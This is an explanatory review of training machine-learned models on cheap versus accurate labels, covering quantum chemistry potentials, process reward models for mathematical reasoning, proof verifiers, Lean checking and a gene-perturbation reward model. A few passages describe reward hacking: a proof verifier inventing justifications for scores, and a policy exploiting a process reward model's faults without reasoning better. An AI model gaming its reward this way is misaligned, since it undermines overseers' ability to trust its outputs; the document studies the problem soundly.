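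Coupled-cluster theory is a family of approximations that approach the exact solution step by step, and chemists treat one member, CCSD(T), as the gold standard for most molecules. Its computing time rises steeply with the size of the molecule. In *Approaching coupled cluster accuracy with a general-purpose neural network potential*, Smith, Nebgen and colleagues (2019) reported that one CCSD(T) calculation on a single processor core took 9 hours for alanine, which has 13 atoms, and 427 hours for aspirin, which has 21.

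Density functional theory (DFT) needs much less computation. It replaces the full description of every electron with the electron density, the amount of electron charge at each point in space. DFT would give exact energies if anyone knew the formula for one component, the exchange-correlation functional. Nobody does, so chemists choose among hundreds of approximations.

A DFT label has essentially no random error, since repeating the calculation gives the same number. Its error is a bias that comes from the chosen functional. Smith and colleagues measured this error on atomization energies (the energy needed to separate a molecule into atoms) for molecules with 10 to 13 non-hydrogen atoms. DFT differed from coupled cluster by 15.9 kcal/mol on average, whereas chemists usually want errors below 1 kcal/mol ("chemical accuracy"). The errors had a standard deviation of only 6.3 kcal/mol, which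 implies that nearly all of them were in the same direction. Fitting a simple correction for each element reduced the average error to 4.9 kcal/mol.

### ANI-1ccx

Smith and colleagues used both kinds of label to train ANI-1ccx, a set of neural networks that predict a molecule's energy from the positions of its atoms. Such models are called machine-learned potentials.

1. Eight networks trained on DFT labels for 5.2 million arrangements of atoms in small molecules made of carbon, hydrogen, nitrogen and oxygen.
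2. About 500,000 of these arrangements received coupled-cluster labels. The first 200,000 were a random sample. Most of the rest were cases on which the networks disagreed with each other, since disagreement is a sign of error.
3. The networks trained again, on the coupled-cluster labels only. Smith and colleagues held about a fifth of each network's parameters fixed so that it would not overfit the smaller dataset.

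Even 500,000 coupled-cluster calculations would have been impractical with the full method, so the labels came from a streamlined version. It cut the calculation time for aspirin from 427 hours to 7.4, with a small loss of accuracy.

One test compared the methods on energy differences between arrangements of the same molecule. The average error was 1.46 kcal/mol for ANI-1ccx, 1.81 for networks trained only on the coupled-cluster labels, and 1.97 for networks trained only on DFT. DFT's own error was 1.42, so ANI-1ccx only matched it here. ANI-1ccx did much better than DFT on a small set of hydrocarbon reactions for which DFT is inaccurate. The average error there was 16.4 kcal/mol for DFT, 19.1 for the networks trained only on DFT, and 2.5 for ANI-1ccx. The first round of training, on DFT labels, had reproduced a large bias in DFT, and the second round, on coupled-cluster labels, removed most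 of it.

Gardner, Schulz and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding multi-fidelity training of machine-learned force-fields*, reused the same dataset with newer network designs. Training first on 174,000 DFT-labelled structures and then on 1,000 coupled-cluster labels cut the error by 92% compared with using the coupled-cluster labels alone. With 100,000 coupled-cluster labels, the reduction was still 70%.

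Gardner and colleagues also found that 45,000 DFT labels followed by 1,000 coupled-cluster labels gave a more accurate model than 10,000 DFT labels followed by 100,000 coupled-cluster labels. In their cost comparisons, they assume that a DFT label costs a tenth as much as a coupled-cluster one, which happens to be the ratio that Mallen and Belrose made up. At that ratio, the first dataset is about eighteen times cheaper than the second.

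A model with more DFT training had a better internal representation of how neighbouring atoms affect each other, and it adapted better to the accurate coupled-cluster labels. Halving its error on DFT energies cut its final error on coupled-cluster energies by about 60%. But after training on DFT alone, every model differed from coupled cluster by about 0.018 eV per atom, regardless of how many labels it had used. That is almost exactly the difference between the DFT and coupled-cluster labels themselves, and is roughly 6 kcal/mol for an average molecule in the dataset.

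Chemistry showed no equivalent of the $1,024 threshold within the range tested, since DFT labels remained useful even alongside 100,000 accurate ones. This is probably because a DFT calculation also gives the force on every atom in three directions, while the coupled-cluster dataset has only energies. For a 14-atom molecule, the forces add 42 numbers to the energy. When Gardner and colleagues first trained a model on DFT energies without forces, for the same molecules that had coupled-cluster labels, it gained nothing. Forces without energies helped a good deal, and the two together reduced the error by up to 65%. A weak yes-or-no label adds no comparable information, because it is only a less reliable version of the correct label.

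A method called xTB needs even less computation, about a thousandth as much as coupled cluster in the same comparison, but its energies differ from coupled cluster's by more than twice as much as DFT's do. Its labels helped less than DFT labels for the same molecules, although they were a reasonable choice when computation was limited. When Gardner and colleagues trained one model on all three kinds of labels, they could replace three-quarters of the DFT labels with xTB labels and lose almost no accuracy.

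Chemists disagree about how many cheap labels to use for each accurate one. Gardner and colleagues still saw gains at 174 to one. *Transfer learning for chemically accurate interatomic neural network potentials* (2022) used the same data but advised against going much above ten to one when accurate labels are scarce. The networks and training procedures differed, so the right ratio may have to be found separately for each model.

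### How newer projects divide the work

Meta's OMol25 dataset uses only high-quality DFT labels, with none from coupled cluster. *The Open Molecules 2025 (OMol25) Dataset, Evaluations, and Models* (Levine, Shuaibi and colleagues, 2025) describes more than 140 million calculations using the ωB97M-V functional, covering 83 elements and systems of up to 350 atoms. The work took 6.6 billion core-hours, mostly on Meta servers that would otherwise have been idle. That is about 47 core-hours per calculation, six times what the streamlined coupled-cluster method needed for aspirin. The systems are larger, with 50 atoms on average, and the settings are strict, so these labels take little computation only relative to coupled cluster on the same system.

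Much of the benefit comes from consistency. Earlier molecular datasets used different DFT methods, and *UMA* (2025), the paper on Meta's family of models, describes this as an obstacle to training one model on all of them. Levine and colleagues recalculated several of these datasets with the new settings.

The most accurate UMA model tested had an average energy error of 1.38 kcal/mol across the test sets. The error was 0.06 kcal/mol for energy differences between shapes of the same molecule and 7.7 kcal/mol for differences between magnetic states of metal-containing molecules. These errors are all measured against DFT, so they don't include DFT's own errors. Dral, Hou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can Machine Learning Potentials Be More Accurate* that a model that already reproduces DFT closely can't correct DFT's faults by fitting it better.

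A second stage of training on more accurate labels can address this. For materials, *High-quality, high-information datasets for universal atomistic machine learning* (2026) describes models trained first on OMat24, a very large DFT dataset, and then on a much smaller one computed with a more demanding kind of DFT. The paper attributes the models' accuracy partly to careful curation of the second dataset, since inconsistent calculations would have added noise that no model could learn. Bian and Carter (2026), in *Transfer Learning Meets Embedded Correlated Wavefunction Theory for Chemically Accurate Molecular Simulations*, applied a similar two-stage method to calcium and carbonate ions in water. They first tested the method by converting a model from one functional to another, and the converted model matched direct results from the second functional to within 1 kcal/mol.

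Microsoft's Skala uses accurate labels to improve DFT itself. It is a neural network that serves as the exchange-correlation functional, the component whose exact formula nobody knows. Luise, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Accurate and scalable exchange-correlation with deep learning*, trained it on about 400,000 energy differences, nearly all from methods at least as accurate as coupled cluster. Fast calculations with an older functional, B3LYP, supplied the input, an approximate electron density for each molecule. Skala learned to predict the accurate energy from that density. Highly accurate densities would have been even harder to compute than accurate energies.

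In use, though, Skala has to compute the density by repeatedly adjusting it until the energy is as low as possible. Luise and colleagues therefore added a short second stage in which the network trained on densities it had produced, again with accurate energies as labels. A functional can get good energies from bad densities if two errors cancel. To check for this, the researchers compared a property of the densities, the dipole moment, with accurate reference values, and found that the densities and energies improved together.

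On GMTKN55, a standard collection of 55 chemistry tests, Skala's weighted average error was 2.80 kcal/mol, compared with 3.23 for ωB97M-V, the functional behind OMol25, which belongs to a class that requires more computation. Skala's accuracy improved as Luise and colleagues added new kinds of chemistry to the training set. Reported errors for some other machine-learned functionals are as low as 2.47, but those functionals were trained on parts of GMTKN55. Skala is already coming into wider use, and *Native implementation of the machine-learned Skala exchange-correlation functional in CP2K* (2026) describes building it into a popular simulation program. A better functional could also improve the quickly computed labels used to train the next generation of potentials.

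### Why a consistent bias is easier to correct

The simplest way to combine the two kinds of label is to learn the difference between them:

accurate energy ≈ DFT energy + learned correction

This is called Δ-learning (delta-learning). The correction is usually smaller than the energy and varies more smoothly from one molecule to the next, so a model can learn it from fewer examples. However, every new molecule needs a DFT calculation, unless a second model predicts the DFT energy.

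The number of accurate labels needed depends on how complicated the bias is, and much less on how large it is. The atomization energies discussed earlier had an average shift of 15.9 kcal/mol and a scatter of 6.3 kcal/mol. If the aim were only to remove the average shift, a random sample of 100 molecules with both labels would be enough to estimate it to within about 6.3/√100, or 0.6 kcal/mol.

In a favourable case, two accurate labels can be enough to calibrate a model trained on less accurate ones. Dral and colleagues studied malonaldehyde, a small molecule in which a hydrogen atom can jump from one oxygen atom to another. They trained a neural network potential on three functionals that differ only in their fraction of exact exchange, and gave the network that fraction as an input. It could then estimate energies for fractions absent from its training data. Two coupled-cluster energies,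 one for the resting molecule and one for the top of the energy barrier, gave the correct barrier height, which the network matched at a fraction of 0.455.

Along the whole jump, the adjusted model's average error was 0.14 kcal/mol, compared with 0.46 to 0.84 for the three functionals it was trained on. It was less accurate when compared with experiment. The hydrogen's quantum tunnelling splits an energy level by a measured 21.6 cm⁻¹ (a unit of energy used in spectroscopy), but the model predicted 29.8. A potential trained on more computationally demanding coupled-cluster data gave 25.3. Dral and colleagues regard it as an open question whether the approach can beat its training methods in a model that covers many different molecules.

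Random errors have no pattern that a correction could be fitted to. If a crowd worker mislabels a random fifth of her examples, checking a hundred of them is enough to estimate her error rate, but it won't show which of her other labels are wrong, so averaging over many labels is still necessary. The small language model's mistakes fall somewhere between these cases, because they recur but don't form a smooth shift that could be estimated from a few correct labels. A wrong yes-or-no label also doesn't show how far off it is.

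*A strategic roadmap for an atomistic machine-learning ecosystem* (2026) warns that DFT's accuracy varies dramatically across the periodic table and between types of chemical bond, and that many machine-learning projects don't account for this properly. A correction learned on organic molecules may be wrong for a metal complex, so each kind of chemistry needs some accurate labels of its own. The roadmap calls for shared reference sets at higher levels of theory. Gardner and colleagues knew of only one public dataset with both coupled-cluster labels and labels that take less computation for the same structures, the one built for ANI-1ccx. It covers only four elements, compared with 83 in OMol25.

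## Automatic labels for the steps of mathematical reasoning

A quantum chemist who doubts a noisy label can run a more accurate calculation. For a step in a mathematical argument, the accurate label has traditionally come from a person who reads and judges the step. Researchers have tried several automatic replacements for that person and have compared some of them with human labels on the same test.

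### PRM800K

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) introduced PRM800K, the best-known set of human step labels, built at OpenAI. A version of GPT-4 wrote solutions to problems from MATH, a set of competition problems with short answers. Human labellers marked each step as positive, negative or neutral, up to the first mistake. They used neutral for ambiguous steps, such as those that were technically valid but misleading. The training set has 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems, or about eleven labels per solution.

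The labellers mostly saw solutions that had a wrong final answer but a high score from the current reward model. The reward model must have scored at least one step wrongly in each of these, so labelling them was likely to improve it. In a simulation where a large reward model stood in for the labellers, choosing solutions at random took about 2.6 times as many labels to get the same result.

The resulting process reward model chose among 1,860 solutions to each test problem, and its choice was right 78.2% of the time. An outcome reward model managed 72.4%, and taking the most common answer 69.6%. The outcome model had about ten times as much training data, since a computer can compare final answers with a key. Because the two training sets differed so much, Lightman and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment with identical solutions for both kinds of model, and step labels won at every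 dataset size. (The large reward model supplied the labels for this experiment, so it was already a test of automatic step labels.)

### Monte Carlo labelling

*Math-Shepherd* (2023), by researchers at Peking University, DeepSeek and elsewhere, replaces the labeller with random sampling, so the method is called Monte Carlo. The method needs the final answer to each problem, but no person has to judge the reasoning.

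1. Cut a solution off just after the step to be labelled.
2. Give the problem and the steps so far to a language model, called the completer, which finishes the solution several times. Math-Shepherd used eight continuations.
3. Compare each final answer with the known one.
4. Record the share that match as a "soft" label, or record a "hard" label, which is 1 if any continuation matches and 0 if none does.

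Suppose the problem is to add the whole numbers from 1 to 20, and the known answer is 210. The first step pairs 1 with 20, 2 with 19 and so on, so each pair adds up to 21. The second step counts ten pairs. Of eight continuations from this point, five multiply 10 by 21 correctly and three make a mistake. The soft label for the second step is 5/8, or 0.625, and the hard label is 1.

Now suppose the second step counts eleven pairs. Most continuations will reach 231, but if one recounts the pairs and reaches the correct answer, 210, the false step gets a hard label of 1. The opposite mistake happens on difficult problems, where the completer may be too weak to finish from a true step. If all eight continuations fail, the true step gets a 0.

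If each continuation has a 10% chance of reaching the known answer, at least one of the eight will do so 57% of the time. A false step with this success rate therefore gets a hard label of "correct" 57% of the time, and a true step with the same rate gets a hard label of "incorrect" 43% of the time. Sampling more continuations reduces the random error in the estimated success rate, but it doesn't remove the systematic error from the completer's abilities, because a low rate could still come from either a false step or a hard problem.

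Math-Shepherd checked its automatic labels against hand labels for 160 steps from GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. With four continuations from a 70-billion-parameter completer, 86% of the hard labels were correct. Accuracy fell as the number of continuations rose, which the paper attributes to wrong steps being labelled correct because one of the extra continuations recovered from the error.

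Sampling from every step also takes a lot of computation. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) reduces it with a binary search for the first error. If no continuation from the middle step succeeds, the error is probably in the first half. Otherwise, the search moves to the second half. A sixteen-step solution needs about four rounds of sampling instead of sixteen.

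The labels were good enough to be useful. When Llama-2-70B wrote 256 solutions to each of 500 MATH problems, the *Math-Shepherd* reward model chose a correct one 44.5% of the time, compared with 40.4% for an outcome reward model. It also did better on MATH than a reward model trained on PRM800K. But the *Math-Shepherd* dataset was four times as large as PRM800K, and the PRM800K labels were for solutions by GPT-4, which differ from those of the open models in the test. The researchers concluded that the effect of the noise in their labels was still undetermined.

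### Human labels, sampling and a model judge

In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) at Alibaba made a closer comparison by training the same seven-billion-parameter model on three kinds of step label. They labelled the same 860,000 solutions once by Monte Carlo sampling and once with a model judge, a general-purpose language model with 72 billion parameters prompted to check each step. The third kind was human labels from PRM800K.

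The main test was ProcessBench, in which a model must find the first wrong step in a solution or conclude that there isn't one. Its F1 score is the harmonic mean of the share of faulty solutions in which the model finds the first error and the share of correct solutions that it accepts. A model that accepts everything therefore scores zero. The last column of the table gives average accuracy on seven other test sets when each reward model chose the best of eight solutions.

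| Training labels | Samples | F1, school problems (GSM8K) | F1, olympiad problems (Omni-MATH) | Average F1 on four sets | Best-of-8 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo | 860,000 | 74.0 | 19.8 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Model judge | 860,000 | 60.9 | 36.1 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Human | 264,000 | 68.2 | 44.3 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

Human labels gave the best average F1 with less than a third of the data. They cover only MATH problems, yet they also gave the best scores on the two harder sets in the test. Monte Carlo labels were the best of the three on school problems but by far the worst on olympiad problems, where the model trained on them found 12% of the first errors and accepted only 54% of the correct solutions. The model trained on the judge's labels accepted 95% of the correct solutions. One would expect a model to reject many correct solutions if its training labels marked hard steps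 as false.

The three rank in reverse order on best-of-8, though the differences are small and none of them beat a simple majority vote, which scored 66.2%. The order plausibly reverses because best-of-N testing checks only final answers, and a Monte Carlo label estimates the chance of reaching the right one. A process reward model can therefore score worse on best-of-N for rejecting a solution that reached the right answer through bad reasoning. When Zhang and colleagues inspected solutions with right answers by hand, they found that faulty reasoning was common and became more so as problems got harder.

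A model trained on Math-Shepherd's published labels found the error in 4% of the ProcessBench solutions of this kind, compared with 38% for a model trained on human labels. Several published process reward models gave their lowest score to the final step in more than 40% of solutions. In practice they had become outcome reward models, and a developer who evaluated them only by best-of-N would not have noticed.

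### Keeping the labels on which two methods agree

Zhang and colleagues then kept only the solutions for which Monte Carlo sampling and the judge gave the same location for the first error, about 40% of the 860,000. A model trained on these was far better at locating errors than one trained on all the Monte Carlo labels, and about as good as one trained on all the judge's labels. The filter saved computation in training but not in labelling, because both methods still had to label every solution.

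Agreement can be misleading when labellers make the same mistakes, but these two methods often fail for different reasons. Sampling fails when the completer is too weak to finish the solution from a correct step, or strong enough to repair a false one. The judge mainly seems to miss errors, since the model trained on its labels accepted nearly all the correct olympiad solutions but found only 22% of the first errors. The rule would still keep a false step if the judge missed it and the completer repaired it.

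Soft and hard labels performed about equally on three million unfiltered samples, but hard labels were clearly better on the 1.5 million left after filtering. The best threshold for hard labels was the most lenient, which marks a step wrong only if all eight continuations fail. A correct step should be labeled correct even if only five of its eight continuations succeed, but a soft label trains the model to score it 0.625.

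The reward models that Alibaba released used this filter and hard labels. The seven-billion-parameter model averaged 73.5 on ProcessBench, and the 72-billion-parameter model averaged 78.3. The smaller one outperformed both the model trained on human labels and the judge, which scored 61.2 when prompted to do the test directly. A developer with plenty of computation and an answer key could therefore do better than the existing human dataset allowed. These results don't show that a filtered automatic label is better than a human one, because the released models probably had several times as much training data.

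### Reward models that reason

The reward models described so far read a step and output a number. In *Process Reward Models That Think*, Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) trained one that writes out its checking before giving a verdict. They had an existing reasoning model write many such checks of solutions from PRM800K, then kept 1,000 whose verdict on every step matched the human label. This used about 8,000 human labels. A 14-billion-parameter model trained on these checks did better on the hardest parts of ProcessBench than the same model trained as an ordinary classifier on all 712,000 labels.

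So few labels were enough because the models could already do much of the checking, and the labels mostly brought out that ability, much as in weak-to-strong generalization. Before training, the models often kept repeating themselves, or started solving the problem themselves and never gave a verdict. Training on completed checks largely fixed this, and the smallest model gained more than 70 points of F1.

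The quality of the labels still mattered. In another experiment, Khalifa and colleagues selected 65,000 checks using human step labels and 128,000 using only the correctness of the final answer. The smaller set produced a substantially better reward model. A check can easily give the right overall verdict on a solution while identifying the wrong step as the error.

A later method gets good results from final answers alone. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model writes out its reasoning, labels each step, and then predicts whether the solution's final answer is right. Training rewards only that last prediction, but the reward reinforces the whole response, including the step labels. Trained on 3,200 solutions without any supplied step labels, a four-billion-parameter model scored 85.2 on ProcessBench, higher than every trained process reward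 model in the comparison but below OpenAI's older o1-mini.

Developers no longer need people to label training steps for competition problems with known answers, but they still need human labels for testing. Scores on ProcessBench are meaningful only because people labelled the first errors. The methods also assume that the answer key is right. A high score on a fixed test doesn't make a reward model safe to train against. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that a model trained to maximise a process reward model's scores can exploit the reward model's faults without reasoning any better.

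### Proofs

Monte Carlo labelling doesn't work for proof problems, because they have no short answer to compare. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) started with expert labels instead and then phased them out.

They collected 17,503 contest problems that required proofs and had a language model attempt them. Mathematical experts scored a sample of the attempts, giving 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for one with a fatal flaw. They trained a second model, the verifier, to list the flaws in a proof and predict the expert's score. Its reward was one minus the difference between the predicted score and the expert's, so predicting 0.5 for a proof that the expert had scored 0 earned a reward of 0.5.

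A verifier could still earn the full reward by giving a bad proof the right low score and inventing the reason. To prevent this, Shao and colleagues had experts rate some of the verifier's written analyses, then used the ratings to train a "meta-verifier" that judges whether the reported problems exist and justify the score. Adding its judgement to the verifier's reward raised the average quality of the analyses from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the scores. However, the meta-verifier also supplied those quality ratings, so the verifier may partly have learned to write analyses that the meta-verifier rates highly, whether or not they are better.

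The verifier then served as the reward model for a proof-writing model. As the proofs improved, their errors became subtler and experts took longer to label them, so Shao and colleagues automated the labelling. The verifier wrote several independent analyses of each new proof, each with a score. Whenever an analysis reported a problem, the meta-verifier assessed it several times, and the analysis counted as valid if most of those assessments confirmed the problem. If enough of the analyses with the lowest score were valid, the proof got that score. If no reported problem was confirmed, the proof got a 1. The remaining proofs were sent to experts or discarded.

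This procedure completely replaced human labelling in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels agreed well with experts in quality checks, but do not give the rate of agreement.

Repeated checking works well against errors that the verifier sometimes detects. If each analysis has an independent 5% chance of finding a certain flaw, eight analyses will all miss it 66% of the time, but 64 will all miss it less than 4% of the time. If the verifier never detects that kind of flaw, the proof passes no matter how many analyses are run. Sending ambiguous proofs to experts doesn't help in this case, because the verifier doesn't flag the proof as ambiguous.

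The results suggest that such blind spots were uncommon, at least on contest problems. The system generated many proofs, revised the best ones, and stopped early if a proof passed all 64 checks. Experts graded the highest-scoring proofs. They accepted its solutions to five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and gave it 118 points out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. For the problems it fully solved, its proof had passed every check. For the others, it could usually identify what was wrong with its own proof.

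### Formal proof checkers

A formal proof checker applies fixed rules, so it doesn't have to be trained to recognize a valid step. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) describes Lean as the most popular proof checker among mathematicians. Lean is a programming language for writing exact mathematical statements and proofs, and a small program called the kernel checks that every inference follows from Lean's rules. If a language model translates a proof into Lean badly, the kernel rejects it, so a model could fail 999 times out of 1,000 and still build up a reliable collection of proofs.

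The kernel can't check whether the theorem in the code is the one the mathematician intended. In Lean, for example, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0, and a statement that looks right can mean something else. A person still has to compare the formal statement with the intended one, though reading a statement and its definitions usually takes far less time than reading the proof.

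This became a practical problem in October 2026, when OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers that its models had produced, in about three hours per result on average. Many came with Lean code. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard warned that AI-written Lean code needs several tests before anyone relies on it, and that nobody had yet run them systematically on the release. According to a passage from his post quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), the code for around 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code didn't state the paper's main theorem. In one case, the paper's headline result was a conjecture from 1960, but the code proved only a corollary, and OpenAI had never claimed otherwise. Three papers without Lean code have since been retracted because of a sign error, the kind of mistake that a proof checker catches.

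*A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) lists the four questions that Buzzard's tests amount to. Does the theorem in the code mean the same as the theorem in the paper? Does Lean accept the code without errors? Does the code actually prove that theorem? Does the proof depend on a bug in Lean's kernel? This last problem is rare but possible, since Lean has had such a bug.

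The largest test so far came in November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities had confirmed that the code proves the hypothesis as stated in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, while no team of experts could have checked 250,000 pages in that time. Another mathematician's 940-page draft proof of the hypothesis, written by hand, appeared the same day as Alpöge's, and within hours readers using AI models had reported problems in it.

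An exact check doesn't give mathematicians everything they want from a proof. Radar Digital's *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (2026) reported on 25 November that there was still no complete human explanation of the proof. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), Benjamin Friedman says he believes results that Lean has verified, but calls this basically an appeal to authority until he has studied them himself.

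Formal tools can also provide labels for ordinary written reasoning. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) cites recent work that uses these tools instead of human annotators to train models that check individual steps. Biology has no equivalent of Lean, so researchers studying gene perturbation have had to adapt the methods that start from a known outcome.

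## Reasoning about gene perturbations without expert step labels

A laboratory can silence a gene and measure which other genes respond. The measurement doesn't explain why they respond, so a biologist would normally have to judge whether a model's explanation is sound. Chan, Hajiramezanali and colleagues (2026), at the biotechnology company Genentech and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, tried to do without the biologist's judgment. In *DC-W2S*, they trained a process reward model on automatic labels for each reasoning step. They concluded that "strategic data curation is more effective than indiscriminate training" on large noisy datasets, but their results support the automatic labels more strongly than the curation.

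### The PerturbQA questions

A cell copies its active genes into RNA, and the amount of RNA it makes from a gene is called the gene's expression. Biologists silenced one gene at a time, reducing its activity, and counted the RNA from the other genes in thousands of single cells. *Contextualizing biological perturbation experiments through language* (Wu, Littman and colleagues, 2025) turned these counts into a benchmark called PerturbQA. Its two questions concern a silenced gene and a second gene in a given cell line, a population of cells that laboratories keep growing for research.

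- Differential expression: does silencing the first gene change the expression of the second?
- Direction of change: if so, does the expression go up or down?

The answers come from measured outcomes, with a statistical test turning noisy counts into a yes or a no. For most cell lines, Wu and colleagues counted a gene as changed if its p-value was below 0.01 and as unchanged if it was above 0.1, and they left out the genes in between. For the K562 line, which two experiments had covered, a change had to appear in both. Each silenced gene contributes up to 20 changed genes and about 100 unchanged ones, so the answer to the first question is yes about one time in seven. Within each cell line, the silenced genes in the test questions don't appear in the training questions.

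Chan and colleagues report F1 scores, where F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of the model's yes answers that are right and the share of true yeses it finds. Based on the class counts Wu and colleagues published, a program that always answered yes to the first question would score about 24 out of 100. One that always answered "up" to the second would average about 64, if "up" counts as the yes, as in PerturbQA. It would score 90 in K562 cells, where most of the changed genes go up.

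Wu and colleagues also built SUMMER, a method that gives a language model summaries of database entries on the two genes, along with the outcomes of similar experiments, and then guides its reasoning with a series of questions. When they read 300 of its answers, they often found cause and effect reversed. For example, suppose gene C controls gene B and is also related to gene A. The model predicts that silencing B will affect A, but it shouldn't, because the influence runs from C to B. A good process reward model would catch this faulty step.

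### Six automatic labellers

To create training data, Chan and colleagues had Qwen3-4B, a small general-purpose language model, answer PerturbQA's training questions step by step. This produced 351,000 reasoning traces with 4.2 million steps, about twelve per trace. Six automatic labellers then marked the steps as correct or incorrect.

- Three were the same model judge, Qwen3-32B, with different background material: database entries about the genes, the entries plus some solved examples, or nothing extra.
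- Three used Monte Carlo labelling, with completers of 1.7, 4 and 7 billion parameters. Each completer continued the reasoning eight times from a given step, and the step's label depended on whether at least half of the continuations reached the measured outcome.

A majority vote among the six gave the final label. Sampling eight continuations from each of three completers for every step produces about 100 million in total, so these labels take little of biologists' time but a lot of computation.

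All six labellers used the measured outcome. Even the judge's prompt included it, along with an instruction to consider whether each step moved the reasoning towards the correct answer. The method therefore replaces expert judgement of the reasoning, but it still needs experiments to provide the correct answers. Because the labellers used the outcome, their labels also partly reflect whether a step leads to the right answer, which is different from whether the step is true.

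The difference matters more here than in mathematics. A false step in a calculation rarely leads to the right number by luck, but a PerturbQA question has only two possible answers. Suppose a completer answers "no change" 86% of the time, regardless of the reasoning so far. It will mark nearly every step as correct when the measured outcome is "no change" and nearly every step as wrong when the outcome is a change, whether or not the steps are sound. Other completers with the same bias will make the same errors.

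### Scoring a label by its neighbours

Chan and colleagues gave each step two reliability scores. The first, self-consensus, measures agreement among the labellers. If *p* is the share of labellers who call the step correct, then

self-consensus = 1 − variance of the labels = 1 − *p*(1 − *p*)

This is 1 when the labellers are unanimous and 0.75 when they split evenly. The second score, neighbourhood consensus, is the average self-consensus of the 20 most similar steps in the dataset:

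neighbourhood consensus = (sum of the 20 neighbours' self-consensus) / 20

A small language model converts each step into a list of 384 numbers representing its meaning, and a search program finds the step's neighbours by looking for the most similar lists. Two steps can have similar wording but concern unrelated biology, so some versions of the method also require the genes to be similar. The CellProfiler version compares genes by how cells look under a microscope after each gene is silenced. The ESM version compares the sequences of the proteins the genes encode.

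The paper's example question is whether silencing the gene ABCF1 in HepG2 cells affects the gene ARCN1. Suppose the measured outcome is "no change", and one step in a trace is the claim that the two genes have no direct link because they work in separate processes. The figures below are invented to show how this step would be scored.

1. The judge accepts the step in two of its three versions. The three completers reach "no change" in seven, six and three of their eight continuations, so two of them accept the step and one rejects it.
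2. Four of the six labellers accept the step, so its majority label is "correct".
3. Its self-consensus is 1 − (4/6 × 2/6) = 0.78.
4. Of its 20 neighbours, 12 have unanimous labels (a score of 1), 5 have a five-to-one split (0.86) and 3 have an even split (0.75). Its neighbourhood consensus is (12 + 5 × 0.86 + 3 × 0.75)/20 = 0.93.
5. If the cut-off for both scores is 0.85, this is a disputed step in an agreed neighbourhood.

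The other three groups are agreed steps in agreed neighbourhoods, agreed steps in disputed neighbourhoods, and disputed steps in disputed neighbourhoods.

Neighbourhood consensus averages how much the labellers agree about the neighbours, and ignores what they agree on. The step above would still score 0.93 if all six labellers had called its 12 unanimous neighbours incorrect. The neighbourhood theory of weak-to-strong generalization and the Anthropic agents' selection rule both depend on how a label compares with its neighbours' labels. Neighbourhood consensus doesn't compare them, so it can't detect a label that contradicts the labels around it. It also gives the highest score to a cluster of steps that all the labellers get wrong in the same way. That could easily happen here, since all six come from the Qwen3 family and all six used the outcome.

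### Balanced sampling and masking

The four groups then guide training in two ways. Balanced sampling chooses whole traces, one at a time, and aims for a quarter of the steps from each group. Suppose the traces chosen so far contain 40% agreed steps in agreed neighbourhoods and only 15% disputed steps in disputed neighbourhoods, with the other two groups in between. The next trace will be the one with the largest share of disputed steps in disputed neighbourhoods. Chan and colleagues argue that training mostly on easy steps, or mostly on noisy ones, would hold the student back. The sampling therefore aims for a quarter of the steps to be ones that both scores rate as unreliable, rather than filtering them out.

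The reward model, which also starts out as Qwen3-4B, reads a trace up to a certain step and gives that step a score between 0 and 1. The loss is −ln(score) if the step's label is "correct" and −ln(1 − score) if it is "incorrect". Masking multiplies a step's loss by 1 if its group is in use and by 0 if it isn't. If the reward model gives the ABCF1 step a score of 0.7, the step adds 0.36 to the loss when its group is in use and nothing otherwise. The model still reads masked steps as part of the trace.

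Chan and colleagues also extended the neighbourhood theory to this setting. Their theorem puts an upper limit on how often the reward model misjudges a step, using the same four quantities as the original: the model's disagreement with the labels, the labels' error rate, the expansion, and the model's inconsistency between neighbours. For example, suppose the majority labels are wrong on 20% of steps and the expansion is 0.8. If the model disagrees with the labels on 20% of steps and is inconsistent on 5%, its true error is at most 12.5%, lower than the labels' 20%.

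The theorem needs several assumptions:

- A step's reliability score equals the probability that its majority label is right.
- Where the model treats neighbours consistently, those neighbours have the same correct label.
- Any large enough set of reliably labelled steps has enough wrongly labelled neighbours.
- The model doesn't disagree with the labels, or treat neighbours inconsistently, too often.

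Small errors in the reliability scores only loosen the limit. But shared mistakes could make the scores very inaccurate, and Chan and colleagues had no correct step labels to check them against.

### Results on PerturbQA

They trained the reward model on three cell lines (K562, HepG2 and Jurkat) and kept a fourth, RPE1, entirely for testing. In the main test, Qwen3-4B answered each question eight times, with the same background material as in SUMMER, and the reward model chose one answer. The table gives F1 averaged over the four cell lines. Its first row follows from PerturbQA's class counts.

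| Method | Differential expression | Direction of change | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" or "up" | 24.4 | 64.5 | 44.5 |
| A single answer | 39.3 | 70.8 | 55.1 |
| Most common of eight answers | 42.1 | 73.4 | 57.8 |
| Model judge chooses | 35.2 | 66.3 | 50.7 |
| Best reward model trained on PRM800K chooses | 46.4 | 70.7 | 58.6 |
| New reward model chooses, all 351,000 traces | 58.8 | 78.2 | 68.5 |

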